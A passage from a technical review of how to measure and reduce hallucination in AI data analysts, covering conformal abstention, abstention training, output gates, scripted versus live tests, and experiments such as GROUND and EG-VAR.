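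The SimpleQA comparison also used unequal coverage. The small GPT-5 model answered 48% of questions and o4-mini answered 99%. If o4-mini had withheld enough answers to reach 48% too, 76% of its remaining answers would have been wrong if it dropped answers at random, and 50% if it dropped only wrong ones. The GPT-5 model was wrong in 54% of its answers, close to the lower figure, so it chose well which questions to answer. But the published figures don't rule out that o4-mini could have matched it with an excellent filter.

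### Setting a threshold from past questions

A developer may prefer to set a limit on errors and use data to choose the threshold for abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. For each question, the system generates one answer and ten further samples, then counts how many of the samples agree with the answer. It abstains if the count is below the threshold.

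To set the threshold, the developer runs the system on n calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, w is the number of questions on which the system would have given a wrong answer. The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The method then guarantees that, on average, no more than 5% of new questions will receive a wrong answer. In their tests with Google's Gemini Pro, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the error rate stayed within the chosen limit.

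The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that answers only 20% of questions can meet a 5% limit even if a quarter of its answers are wrong. The method uses this measure because its proof requires an error rate that never rises as the threshold for answering rises. Raising the threshold can't add wrong answers, but it can increase the share of given answers that are wrong if it removes proportionally more right answers than wrong ones.

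Agreement between samples is an imperfect sign of correctness. An analyst that picks the same wrong revenue table every time will give consistent but wrong answers. The guarantee still holds because such mistakes also occur on the calibration questions, but excluding them requires a higher threshold, which reduces coverage.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same pool. The guarantee no longer applies if the kind of question changes, such as when a company calibrates its AI analyst on questions from the sales team and then opens it to the finance team.

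Terven and colleagues used a different calibration method, without this guarantee, but their results suggest how much error rates can rise on a new dataset. They calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At the 0.65 threshold, the error rate among the questions it answered rose from 16.2% on TriviaQA to 45.7% on NQ-Open. At 0.85, it rose from 11.3% to 33.8%, more than double the 15% that the threshold allows. Always abstaining would have scored higher than the selector on NQ-Open.

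### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty for mistakes into training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn the most. In an earlier phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained three open models with each of two rewards. One reward, like accuracy, gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention. The other deducted points for mistakes. They then scored both versions of each model with penalties on two sets of new questions, and the version trained with penalties did better in all six comparisons. This is the most direct evidence here that the incentive argument holds in practice, although the test used the same kind of scoring as the second reward. Only one of the six penalty-trained results was better than always abstaining.

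In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, while a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining scores r, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They used medical exam questions with four options, so a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. At r = −0.5 the threshold is also 25%, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering, and neither of their two models ever abstained.

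At r = 0.3, which implies a threshold of 65%, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions, while the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on all of them. Compared with the untrained model, which always had to choose an option, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions and its right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%. Its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 32.5% to about 18%, so it had learned to abstain more often on questions it was likely to get wrong. Granite had been right less than half the time, so abstaining on every question earned a higher reward than answering every question, and it never learned the better strategy of answering only some. The test set had only about 100 questions, too few for small differences to be reliable.

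On open-ended maths problems, reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training it had almost never said "I don't know", so there was hardly anything to reward. Jha and colleagues then trained it first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. This version was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%, while the version trained by reward alone was right on 66% and wrong on 34%. Under the penalty formula, the abstaining version scores higher only if the threshold is above about 0.8.

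Terven and colleagues explain why this kind of training can stall. Their method compares the reward for each sampled response with the average for other responses to the same question. If every response is an attempted answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison cancels out the reduction. None of their three changes to the training produced a consistent gain across three repeated runs. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward had depended on the threshold.

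The separate selector beat the calibrated filter on TriviaQA in all three of its runs. Training the selector took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours for each reinforcement-learning run. Terven and colleagues gave the selector only the question and the proposed answer, but a selector for an AI analyst could also inspect the query and the rows it returned.

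## What a test without a live model can and cannot measure

A gate, such as a trained selector or a rule that compares figures with query results, can only remove errors that the model makes, so how much it reduces hallucination depends on how often the model makes them. Testing the gate on scripted answers is cheap and takes seconds, but it can't measure this reduction because the script doesn't show how often the model makes those errors.

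### What determines the delta

Suppose a model answers every question, and a gate either passes each answer to the user or replaces it with an abstention. Three probabilities determine the outcome:

- h is the probability that the model proposes an unsupported answer (counting false answers as unsupported).
- r is the probability that the gate blocks an unsupported answer.
- f is the probability that the gate blocks a sound answer.

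| Share of all questions | Formula | If h = 0.20, r = 0.80, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate without the gate | h | 20% |
| Hallucination rate with the gate | h(1 − r) | 4% |
| Hallucination delta | hr | 16 points |
| Abstention rate with the gate | hr + (1 − h)f | 20% |

In this example, the gate blocks 16 unsupported answers and 4 sound ones per 100 questions. The user sees the other 80 answers, 4 of them unsupported, so the answered-error rate is 5%.

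The same gate is much less useful behind a better model. If h were 0.02, the gate would block 1.6 unsupported answers and 4.9 sound ones per 100 questions. The delta would be 1.6 points, and users would lose about three sound answers for each hallucination avoided. On a scripted path that never fabricates anything, h is 0, so the delta is 0 regardless of how well the gate catches errors, and the gate can only block sound answers.

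This follows from the formula, and live results show the same dependence on h. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for one safeguard on six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Averaged over six benchmarks, the safeguard lowered the 8B model's hallucination rate by about 10 points, from 21%, and the 70B model's by about 5 points, from 13%. It removed nearly half of the smaller model's hallucinations and about two fifths of the larger one's, so most of the difference between the 10-point and 5-point drops comes from the starting rates.

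### Four uninformative deltas

If both arms of a test are scripted, the hallucination rate is zero in each, so the test shows no difference between them. A template that copies the revenue total from a query result into a sentence can't invent a reason for the rise, with or without a gate. Real systems can also contain paths that bypass the model. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about electricity networks. When asked for the maximum load at one point on a test network, its model gave a figure of about 127 MW without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The developers sensibly added a fixed-rule classifier that recognises such questions and sends them straight to the calculation. The system also has a scanner that looks for ungrounded figures in the model's answers, but testing it on the rerouted questions would show no effect because the model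 no longer answers them.

A live model may also produce no hallucinations for a gate to remove. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, an instruction to abstain alone brought GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to 0% hallucination. Adding the gate lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one item.

Injecting errors makes h positive, but the developer chooses its value. With r = 0.80, a script with 50 false answers in 100 gives a delta of 40 points, and one with 10 gives a delta of 8. The test does measure r for the injected errors, but r is an average over kinds of error, and live models make those kinds in different proportions. If a gate catches 95% of wrong figures and 10% of invented causes, r is about 53% on a script with equal numbers of each. For a live model whose errors are four fifths invented causes and one fifth wrong figures, r is 27%.

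*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tests a gate that rejects any tool call whose name or arguments don't match a registry of the available tools. In one scripted test, Iyer gave 400 calls the arguments of a different tool, and the gate let 15.25% of them through because the two tools happened to accept the same arguments. With another set of tools, only 1.5% got through. Live models almost never made this mistake, so neither figure helps much in predicting how many bad calls would get past the gate in use.

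A third kind of delta is uninformative because the system's design guarantees a score of zero, and the evaluator scores the system with the same rule the gate uses. Iyer also sent ten live models a total of 1,200 prompts written to provoke bad calls, and got 322 bad calls. A system without the registry check would have executed all 322, and a system with it would have executed none. Iyer points out that both results are true by definition, because the test counts any call the system doesn't reject as executed, and the scorer uses the same registry as the gate. In the formula, r is 1 by definition, so the delta equals h. The informative result is the number of bad calls, which Iyer needed live models to measure.

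When the gate and the scorer share a rule, the scorer also misses errors in that rule. If the registry lists the wrong arguments for a tool, both will make the same mistake. Or a gate might accept only revenue queries that use the company's approved definition. The rate of unapproved definitions is then zero, even if the approved one doesn't subtract refunds and every revenue figure is wrong. Systems that check queries against governed definitions, such as *GROUND* (2026), can report some zero rates for this reason. Scoring the answers against figures from a source that the gate doesn't use avoids this problem.

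Finally, a system that abstains on everything has r = 1 and f = 1, so its delta is h, the largest any gate can achieve. A program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would also score 100% on some tests, such as the 100-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, in which every question lacks the evidence for an answer.

Heavy abstention also makes a low error rate harder to interpret. On the stricter of Iyer's two interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to make a call on 70% and 75% of the prompts, respectively. The 18 and 15 calls they did make were all valid, which counts in their favour, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

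### What replay can measure

Replay avoids invented errors because the recorded answers contain mistakes a real model made. The evaluator runs the gate over the recordings and compares its decisions with labels, usually from human annotators. This gives r and f for those answers.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) ran a test without a live model on part of HALO, FlowX.AI's six-layer design for business AI systems. They argue that layers of checks can keep most unsupported answers from reaching users but, despite the paper's title, accept that some will still get through.

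Their test used RAGTruth, a public collection of responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2. Human annotators had marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The check under test looks for each response's values in the source text, allows for near matches, tests whether related figures add up, and combines the results into a grounding score. Răduță and colleagues chose the threshold on 15,090 responses and then applied it to 2,700 others, with these results:

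| Task | h | r | f | F1 | F1 if the gate blocked everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 responses | 35% | 84% | 64% | 0.556 | 0.52 | 0.640 |
| Structured record to text | 64% | 95% | 90% | 0.776 | 0.78 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 23% | 48% | 38% | 0.341 | 0.37 | 0.575 |
| Question answering | 18% | 91% | 76% | 0.338 | 0.30 | 0.569 |

The paper gives r (as "recall"), F1 and AUROC. The other columns are calculated from its figures. F1 combines r with precision, the share of blocked responses that contain a hallucination. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random hallucinated response as more suspect than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

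If the score were used as a gate at this threshold, the share of all responses that reach users with a hallucination would fall from 35% to about 6%. But the gate would withhold 71% of responses, including most of those without a hallucination, and 19% of the responses users still saw would contain one.

Răduță and colleagues describe the check as strong when the task is to turn a structured record into text, which is close to an AI analyst's work than the other tasks are. The F1 of 0.776 is weak support for this, because nearly two thirds of those responses contained a hallucination, so a gate that blocked every response would have scored 0.78. The actual gate came close to that, blocking about 90% of the sound responses. F1 does not count sound answers that are let through, so a threshold chosen to maximise it can produce a gate that blocks nearly everything. The AUROC of 0.667 is better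 evidence that the score carries some information, though not a lot.

A different threshold gives a more usable result. Withholding the lowest-scoring half of the responses raised the share of sound responses among the rest from 65.1% to 76.0%. A simpler check that accepted only exact matches reached 75.0%, so the near matches and the arithmetic added little. Language-model judges ranked the responses much better, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging a judge's score with the grounding score did not improve AUROC.

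That last result matters for HALO's main argument, that the share of errors that escape is the product of the shares each layer misses. Two gates that each miss 20% of unsupported answers let 4% through if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same answers. Răduță and colleagues tested two of the six layers and didn't report how far the two layers' misses overlap, so it's still unknown how much stacking layers helps. The paper also gives illustrative figures for a fictional insurer, whose hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08.

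### When the safeguard changes what the model writes

The RAGTruth responses come from models that had no HALO around them. A live model may write something different once a developer adds a safeguard, because the safeguard can bring new context, new instructions or requests for revision. The model's error rate then differs between the two arms. If h₀ is the rate in the comparison system and h₁ is the rate at which the model proposes unsupported answers with the safeguard in place, the delta is

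h₀ − h₁(1 − r)

Suppose h₀ is 0.20 and a developer adds a gate with r = 0.80 and also adds a list of business definitions to the prompt. If the definitions help and h₁ is 0.10, the final rate is 2% and the delta is 18 points. If the longer prompt makes the model less accurate and h₁ is 0.40, the final rate is 8% and the delta is 12 points. A replay of the old answers would give 16 points in both cases. The gate's r may also change, because the remaining errors may be easier or harder to catch. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding a stage to the software around a model can also change what the model produces in earlier stages.

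Replay is even less informative about a gate that sends answers back for revision. The recordings contain no revised answers, so only a live run can show how good the revisions are. In the first example, the gate blocked 20 answers in 100. Suppose the model now gets one chance to revise each of them, half of the revisions are unsupported, and the gate catches only half of those because the new wording avoids whatever triggered it. Another 5 unsupported answers then reach users, which raises the hallucination rate from 4% to 9%. Abstentions drop from 20% to about 6%, so the developer might still prefer this version.

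*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines when an organisation can use logs to judge a change to an agent. Logs can show the effect of a gate that only stops the agent, if they record enough detail, the organisation has decided how to count a stopped run, and nothing else changes. Measuring the effect of a gate that lets the agent try again usually requires new runs, which can start from a state saved at the point where the gate stepped in. The paper also found that telling the agent about the gate changed its behaviour, so logs from an agent that hadn't been told about it gave the wrong prediction.

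A recording of an agent can stop matching a live run within a step or two. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this with agents that fix software bugs, swapping the model partway through a run and comparing what followed with the recording. After an early switch to a larger model, the new run matched only the first 3% of the remaining recorded steps before diverging, compared with 8% after an early switch to a smaller model. Some of this divergence was noise, since runs restarted with the same model matched only 27% and 74% of the remaining steps in the two set-ups.

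Gonuguntla also used the recordings to predict which runs would succeed after a switch. The predictions missed all three runs that succeeded and wrongly included two others. These are only five cases, from agents that hardly ever succeeded. Replacing the model is also a bigger change than adding a gate, so the percentages don't apply to gates. But the cause of the divergence, that each action determines what the agent sees next, is present in any agent that works in steps. Gonuguntla considers replay sound for single-turn queries. By the same reasoning, replay should work for an analyst that writes one answer behind a gate that can only block it, as long as the model has no information about the gate.

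### A missing record and a verified zero

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, presents a fully scripted test. Two data centres, F-A and F-B, must together supply 600 kW, and F-B has 400 kW available. In one case, F-A's record lists 0 kW of capacity, so there is a real shortage of 200 kW. In another, F-A's record is missing. The baseline program uses a common line of code that replaces a missing value with zero, so it reports a 200 kW shortage in both cases. Song's corrected program reports the shortage only when the zero is verified. When the record is missing, it returns "insufficient evidence" and names F-A as the site without data.

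Song then writes that a language model summarising the baseline's output "would confidently tell an executive that capacity was exhausted". This is conjecture, because the paper describes the test as having no LLM in the loop, and both versions are deterministic programs. It is plausible, since the baseline marks its result as complete and a model that saw only that output would have no sign that a record was missing. But a model with access to the original records might notice the gap, and a model given "insufficient evidence" might still guess a figure. A developer would have to run a model on both outputs to find out how much the correction helps.

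In a third case, the two sites have enough capacity and both programs are right. The baseline is therefore wrong in one of the three cases and the corrected program in none. The baseline's 33% error rate reflects only which cases Song wrote, so the result does not show hallucination falling from 33% to 0%. Song doesn't claim that it does, and calls a controlled study with a named model the most important next step. The paper's other case study, about approving product reviews, uses constructed numbers and also involves no model.

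The distinction between a missing record and a verified zero also applies to test results. When a scripted test reports zero hallucinations, the hallucination rate is missing rather than zero, because the test ran no model that could hallucinate.

Software teams make this mistake with automated checks too. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that approved a company's software for about two weeks although some of its checks had never run. One database wasn't ready, so neither of the two false-alarm tests ran, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The gate counted failures only among the tests that had produced a result, found none, and passed the release. Jeon fixed this by comparing the number of completed tests with the number expected and adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release.

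*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of automated checkers. The checkers returned an error for 84 of 233 test cases. Those cases dropped out of the denominator, and the rate for the rest looked perfect. An evaluator of an AI analyst can avoid both problems by publishing the number of live answers beside each hallucination rate and writing "not measured" where that number is zero.

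### What scripted tests are good for

Scripted tests are still worth running often. Song argues that calling live models and services after every code change is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. The data-centre tests found the missing-record fault in under 0.05 seconds and used no tokens. When a scripted test fails, the developer also knows the code is at fault, because the model's behaviour can't have changed between runs.

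Scripts can also cover errors that live models rarely make. Iyer used a program to generate test calls for this reason, and the registry gate blocked all 1,200 that named a nonexistent tool, used the wrong set of arguments or gave a value of the wrong type. It also passed all 400 valid calls. Code that matches its specification is guaranteed to produce this result, so the test is a useful check of whether the code does match. A gate that fails to block "Revenue rose 40%" when the table shows 4% isn't ready for a test with a live model.

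A test without a live model needs cases in which the release gate should fail. Jeon wrote eleven tests for the repaired gate and also ran them on the old code, where six failed. Jeon recommends including an input on which every check fails to run, because a rule that only counts violations will pass that input.

Song's method uses scripted model responses only at the lowest of four levels of testing. At the higher levels, the actual model runs against mock tools that return recorded data. Song calls this replay, but the model writes new answers, so it is a live test in the sense used here. It costs less than connecting the model to real databases, and every version of the system gets the same data. However, a new version may send a query that has no recorded response. Song therefore recommends confirming any improvement on a small share of real traffic before relying on it.

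## Experiments with live models on databases and business metrics

Four papers from 2026 ran live models on databases or tables, with and without a safeguard against wrong answers. The safeguards range from a document of business definitions that the model may ignore to a rule that every answer must carry a software-checked proof. All four papers report large improvements, but the conditions they compared often differed in what the model knew as well as in the safeguard, and some of the reported zeros follow from the design.

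### Giving the model business definitions

A model that sees only a database's schema (the list of its tables and columns) has to guess what a company means by its terms. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, a paper from Cube, a company that makes a semantic layer, tested how much it helps to write those meanings down. The model received a document of about 9,000 characters that explained how to calculate each metric, which tables to use and what oddities to expect in the data, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

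The test used 100 questions about a Microsoft sample database of retail sales. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote one SQL query per question with the schema alone, and one with the schema and the document. They had no tools and no second attempt. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the queries by comparing the rows each returned with those from a reference query. The results cover 99 questions because one reference query ran out of memory.

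| Model | Right, schema only | Right, with document | Gain in points | Questions newly right | Questions newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 | 27 | 4 |

If the document made no difference, a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur about 0.15% of the time. The other two splits would be even less likely.

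The document prevented errors that are easy to make. The inventory table records each product's stock every day, and models that saw only the schema often added up all the days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. The document includes an instruction to use the latest day. The data also ends in 2009, so a query for "last quarter" that counted back from today's date returned nothing.

The gain reflects how the models used the document, since they could have ignored it, and each model did worse with it on four to eight questions. The size of the gain is harder to generalize to another company, because the benchmark deliberately includes questions that depend on the database's oddities, and the document lists those oddities. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset but had not seen the final questions. A document that missed some of the oddities would presumably have helped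 less.

The paper mentions hallucination in its title but reports no separate hallucination rate. If every failed question counted as a hallucination, the rate would fall from 49.5% to 32.3% for Opus, from 53.5% to 31.3% for Sonnet and from 54.5% to 31.3% for GPT-5.4. These figures are upper limits because the failures include queries that returned nothing, where a user can at least see that something went wrong.

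The test had no category for abstention either. The judge could mark an answer as a pass or a fail, or exclude the question if the reference query was faulty. A model that asked which kind of "sales" the user meant would presumably have failed. The results therefore can't show whether the document changed how often the models declined to answer.

### Restricting the model to listed identifiers

*Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026) tested enforcement on a narrower kind of error. The experiment gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 12 tools for analysing data from six simulated factories, each in a different industry. Most of the tools take a code, such as S4 for the bonding station in the aerospace factory. In one arm, the tool's definition listed the valid codes and the platform refused any other value. In the other, the model could enter any text. Both arms received the same 72 questions, 12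 per factory.

| Outcome | Listed codes only | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 0 | 31 |
| Empty result | 0 | 27 |
| Correct result | 72 | 14 |

Most of the invented codes were sensible names for the right thing. For example, the model wrote "CNC-Bay-1" for the machining station, whose code is S1. In four cases it imitated the style of the real codes, as when it wrote "BOND-VOID-002" and the list had "BND-VOID-001".

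The published hallucination rate for the free-text arm is 43%, or 31 of 72 calls. That count leaves out 27 empty results, because Chethan defines an empty result as a valid query that found no data. But the paper's error analysis later attributes all 27 to invented identifiers that matched nothing in the database. Counting them as hallucinations raises the rate to 81%, or 58 of 72. The model also wrongly treated the empty results as a sign that no data was available, so an engineer who asked about defects at the bonding station might conclude that the factory had recorded none.

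Chethan correctly calls the zero in the other arm "an architectural guarantee" that holds for any model, so it gives no information about Qwen. The 72 correct results are more informative if the marking checked that each code was the right one, because a list can't stop a model from choosing the drilling station when the question is about bonding.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from enforcement, because the free-text model never saw the valid codes and couldn't have guessed, for example, that the bonding station is called S4. Of the 14 correct results in that arm, 11 came from tools that needed no code, and the other three reused codes from earlier in the same conversation. A third arm, in which the model could read the list of codes but enter any text, would show how often it enters something not on the list. Chethan says the study's most significant limitation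 is that it used a single model.

The guarantee also depends on the list being correct. When Chethan switched the software from the aerospace factory to the pharmaceutical one, an old list stayed in memory and the system rejected three valid failure codes. The number of invented identifiers would still have been zero, so a test that counted only those would have missed the problem.

### Checking each query before it runs

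GROUND combines business definitions with enforcement. Suppose the manager of a car company's West region asks for last month's service revenue. The system gives the model the question, the approved metrics, the approved ways to join tables and the manager's access rule, which limits the results to dealers in the West. (Database engineers call a rule of this kind row-level security.)

The model replies with either an SQL query or an abstention. It can ask for clarification, or reject a metric, table or breakdown that the company hasn't defined. If it writes a query, code checks that:

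- the tables and columns exist
- the formula is the approved one
- the joins are approved
- the query counts the right unit, such as repair orders instead of the separate lines within each order
- the required filters and the access rule are present
- the query won't scan far more data than it needs

If a check fails, the code sends the model a list of the faults, and the model either revises the query or abstains. It can make up to three revisions.

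*GROUND* compares this system with three simpler ones, all running Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data. The systems should write a query for 82 of the questions and abstain on the other 18.

| Arm | What the model received | Any hallucination | Broke the access rule | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Full schema | 79% | 78% | 0% |
| Retrieval | Descriptions of tables that matched the question's keywords | 54% | 53% | 0% |
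| Definitions only | Approved metrics and breakdowns | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| GROUND | Definitions, joins and access rule, with checks and revisions | 0% | 0% | 95% |

A hallucination here means a query that breaks at least one of six kinds of rule. This definition covers more than false or unsupported answers, because a correct figure also counts if the user had no right to see it.

The drop from 79% to 54% is not an improvement, because the retrieval arm produced only 53 working queries, compared with 78 in the direct arm. It often couldn't find the table it needed, so it rejected answerable questions or wrote queries that failed. In both arms, the number of working queries equals the number of access rule violations, so every working query appears to have broken the rule.

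GROUND correctly abstained on 17 of the 18 questions that called for abstention, only slightly more than the direct and definitions-only arms, which did so on 16 each. The retrieval arm did so on 13. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the direct arm and took about 1.3 times as long.

GROUND had a hallucination rate of zero, but four of its 82 results differed from the reference. In three, the question didn't name a year, so the system used the year to date while the reference query assumed 2025. The rules don't cover this kind of unstated assumption. The fourth result had the right numbers in a different layout.

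### What the comparison arms were never told

Only GROUND received the access rules and the approved joins. The definitions-only arm's prompt included the identity of the person asking but not what that person was allowed to see. That arm broke access rules on 35 questions and used unapproved joins on five. These breaches of rules missing from its prompt account for its entire 40% hallucination rate.

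*GROUND* concludes that "only enforcement delivers governance". The experiment doesn't establish this, because no arm had the rules without the checks. One of the paper's figures suggests that having the rules accounted for most of the drop in violations. Only nine of the 82 questions that called for a query triggered a revision, so on the other 73 the model's first draft passed every check. The loop can have removed violations from at most nine of these questions, whereas the arm given only definitions had violations on 40. Nine queries that might expose another dealer's data would still be too many for most companies, so the loop may well be worth having.

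The scoring also favours GROUND because the evaluation reuses the revision loop's checks, so it misses any errors they miss. The other arms got no feedback from these checks and no chance to revise.

The author acknowledges that this alignment is favourable and offers two replies. One is a self-test in which the checks raised no warnings on the reference queries. This shows that the checks don't raise false alarms on correct queries, but not that they catch faulty ones, and the author concedes that they may miss some. Software also generated 70 of the reference answers from the same definitions that the checks use, so agreement between them was to be expected.

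The stronger reply is a second test on real data, with reference queries that the author wrote by hand instead of generating them from the definitions. It uses 271,718 vehicle-safety complaints from a US government agency, and an added access rule lets each carmaker's analysts see only complaints about their own company. On 40 questions, the results were:

| Arm | Any hallucination | Right values |
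|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78% | 65% |
| Retrieval | 68% | 62% |
| Definitions only | 33% | 68% |
| GROUND | 0% | 100% |

The scorer compared GROUND's results with the independent reference, so the 100% score doesn't depend on GROUND's own checks. In three more runs on these questions, Opus scored 97% each time. These results are the best evidence that the system gives better answers rather than merely satisfying its own rules. However, the other arms still lacked the access rule, and access-rule violations again account for all of the hallucinations in the definitions-only arm.

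In the table, the direct arm broke a rule on 78% of the questions and gave the right values on 65% of those that called for a query. These groups overlap, so at least a dozen answers counted as hallucinations even though their values matched the reference. This can happen because a missing filter counts as a violation even when adding it wouldn't change the result. The scoring of values was also lenient, since it accepted results that included other values alongside the reference values.

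### Enforced and judgement-dependent properties

*GROUND* distinguishes enforced properties, which a fixed check decides, from properties that depend on the model's judgement. For example, code can check whether a query contains a filter, but recognising that a question asks for something the company has never defined is much harder for code, so GROUND leaves that to the model.

A further 40 questions on the vehicle data test the boundary between the two. Sixteen ask for metrics that sound plausible but that nobody has approved, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index". The author deliberately left these off GROUND's list of metrics to refuse. Other questions use everyday names that the database doesn't, such as "Chevy", or ask for data the user isn't allowed to see. Four models answered each question three times with GROUND and once in each of the two arms without business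 definitions. The figures "without" GROUND are the average of those two arms.

With GROUND, violation rates for the enforced properties were zero for every model in every run. Without it, the models left out required filters on 41% to 48% of questions and broke access rules on 7.5% to 13%. Rates for the other properties varied much more. The last column is calculated from the previous two and covers only questions that required a query.

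| Model | Invented metrics, without → with GROUND | Queries that ran | Right values | Wrong, of queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% → 7.5% | 95% → 100% | 50% → 86% | 47% → 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% → 4% | 95% → 97% | 71% → 91% | 25% → 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% → 1% | 87% → 68% | 61% → 60% | 30% → 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70% → 4% | 95% → 63% | 32% → 25% | 66% → 60% |

Opus's 7.5% corresponds to three of 40 questions. When a question asked for a year-over-year change, which the company hadn't defined, Opus wrote its own growth formula in all three runs, and the query passed every enforced check.

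Llama's results show that a system can prevent rule violations without making answers accurate. With GROUND, Llama never left out a filter or broke an access rule, and it almost stopped inventing metrics. But it gave the right values on only 25% of the questions that called for a query, fewer than without GROUND, and about three in five of the queries that ran returned wrong values. The paper describes a governed weak model as "safe, not smart", but errors this frequent make it unsafe for a manager to act on Llama's figures.

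GPT-5.2 and Llama also produced far fewer working queries with GROUND, which may explain part of the drop in invented metrics, since a model that returns no query can't invent a metric. The paper attributes some of Llama's failures to the long prompt, about 10,000 tokens. Llama abstained in 71% of the cases where it should have, up from 12%, and Opus in 86%, up from 76%. The paper doesn't report false abstentions, so the missing queries could be refusals or broken SQL.

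The starting rates for invented metrics need the same caution as those for access rules. A model that has never seen the list of approved metrics can reasonably divide injuries by complaints to get an injury rate, but the scorer counts that as a hallucination. The low rates with GROUND are better evidence, because those models had the list and could still have used metrics that weren't on it.

*Semantic Layers* claims that the gains from an advisory document are a lower bound on what enforcement could achieve. In these experiments, adding both definitions and enforcement left accuracy the same or slightly lower for GPT-5.2 and Llama. The questions were different and much harder, so this result doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that enforcement can reduce the number of correct answers.

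### Requiring a proof for each answer

GROUND checks the query but not the conclusion the model draws from the result. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes a system called EG-VAR that covers this last step. It releases an answer only with a formal proof that the answer follows from the outputs of its tools. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, has to accept the proof. For the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", the system works like this:

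1. It translates the question into a formal goal, which is to name a crater and show that its diameter is the largest in the table.
2. The model calls a tool, which finds the largest diameter, 78 km, and the name in the same row, Cleopatra. The software records both as facts that the proof may use. The model can't add facts of its own.
3. A rule prepared for this table states that the "name" column identifies the crater. The proof needs this rule to get from a statement about cells to a statement about craters.
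4. The model proposes "Cleopatra" with a proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can try again, and if it keeps failing, the system abstains.

Every verified answer therefore has a tool output behind it. But the design doesn't guarantee that the formal goal matches what the user meant or that the rule for the table is right.

Ren tested EG-VAR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions about tables from TableBench. The baseline used the same model and tools but did not require proof.

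| | Same tools, no proof | EG-VAR, goal prepared in advance | EG-VAR, model writes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference | 114 (95%) | 120 (100%) | 101 (84%) |
| Gave a different answer | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Gave no answer | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The perfect score depends on goals that Claude Sonnet had drafted and GPT-5.4 had reviewed before the test. A goal specifies the column, the filter and the calculation, so it settles most of the interpretation in advance. One of the baseline's six misses was on the question "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The baseline gave a time of day, but the reference answer was a date, which the prepared goal specified. Ren acknowledges that proof checking alone did not close this gap. Giving the baseline the same goals would have shown what the proofs added. The baseline also had no way to abstain, so this comparison can't show whether proofs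 lead to better abstention.

In normal use nobody prepares the goal, so the last column better indicates how the system would perform. There the number of matching answers fell below the baseline's, from 114 to 101. Ren attributes four of the 11 answers that differed to mistakes in translating the question, five to ambiguous questions and two to errors in the benchmark. One question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. The model left "top five" out of the goal, so Lean certified 241.6 with a valid proof that answered a different question. The correct answer was 276.06.

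If the ambiguous questions and benchmark errors aren't counted as wrong, EG-VAR was wrong on four of its 112 answers, or 3.6%. With the same allowance for the question about "time", the baseline was wrong on five of 120, or 4.2%. These counts are too small to show that the fully automatic system gives fewer wrong answers on ordinary questions. It also failed to answer eight questions that had answers, a false abstention rate of about 7%. In a separate case study, the system abstained because the rules prepared for a table didn't cover the sum it needed, while the baseline answered correctly.

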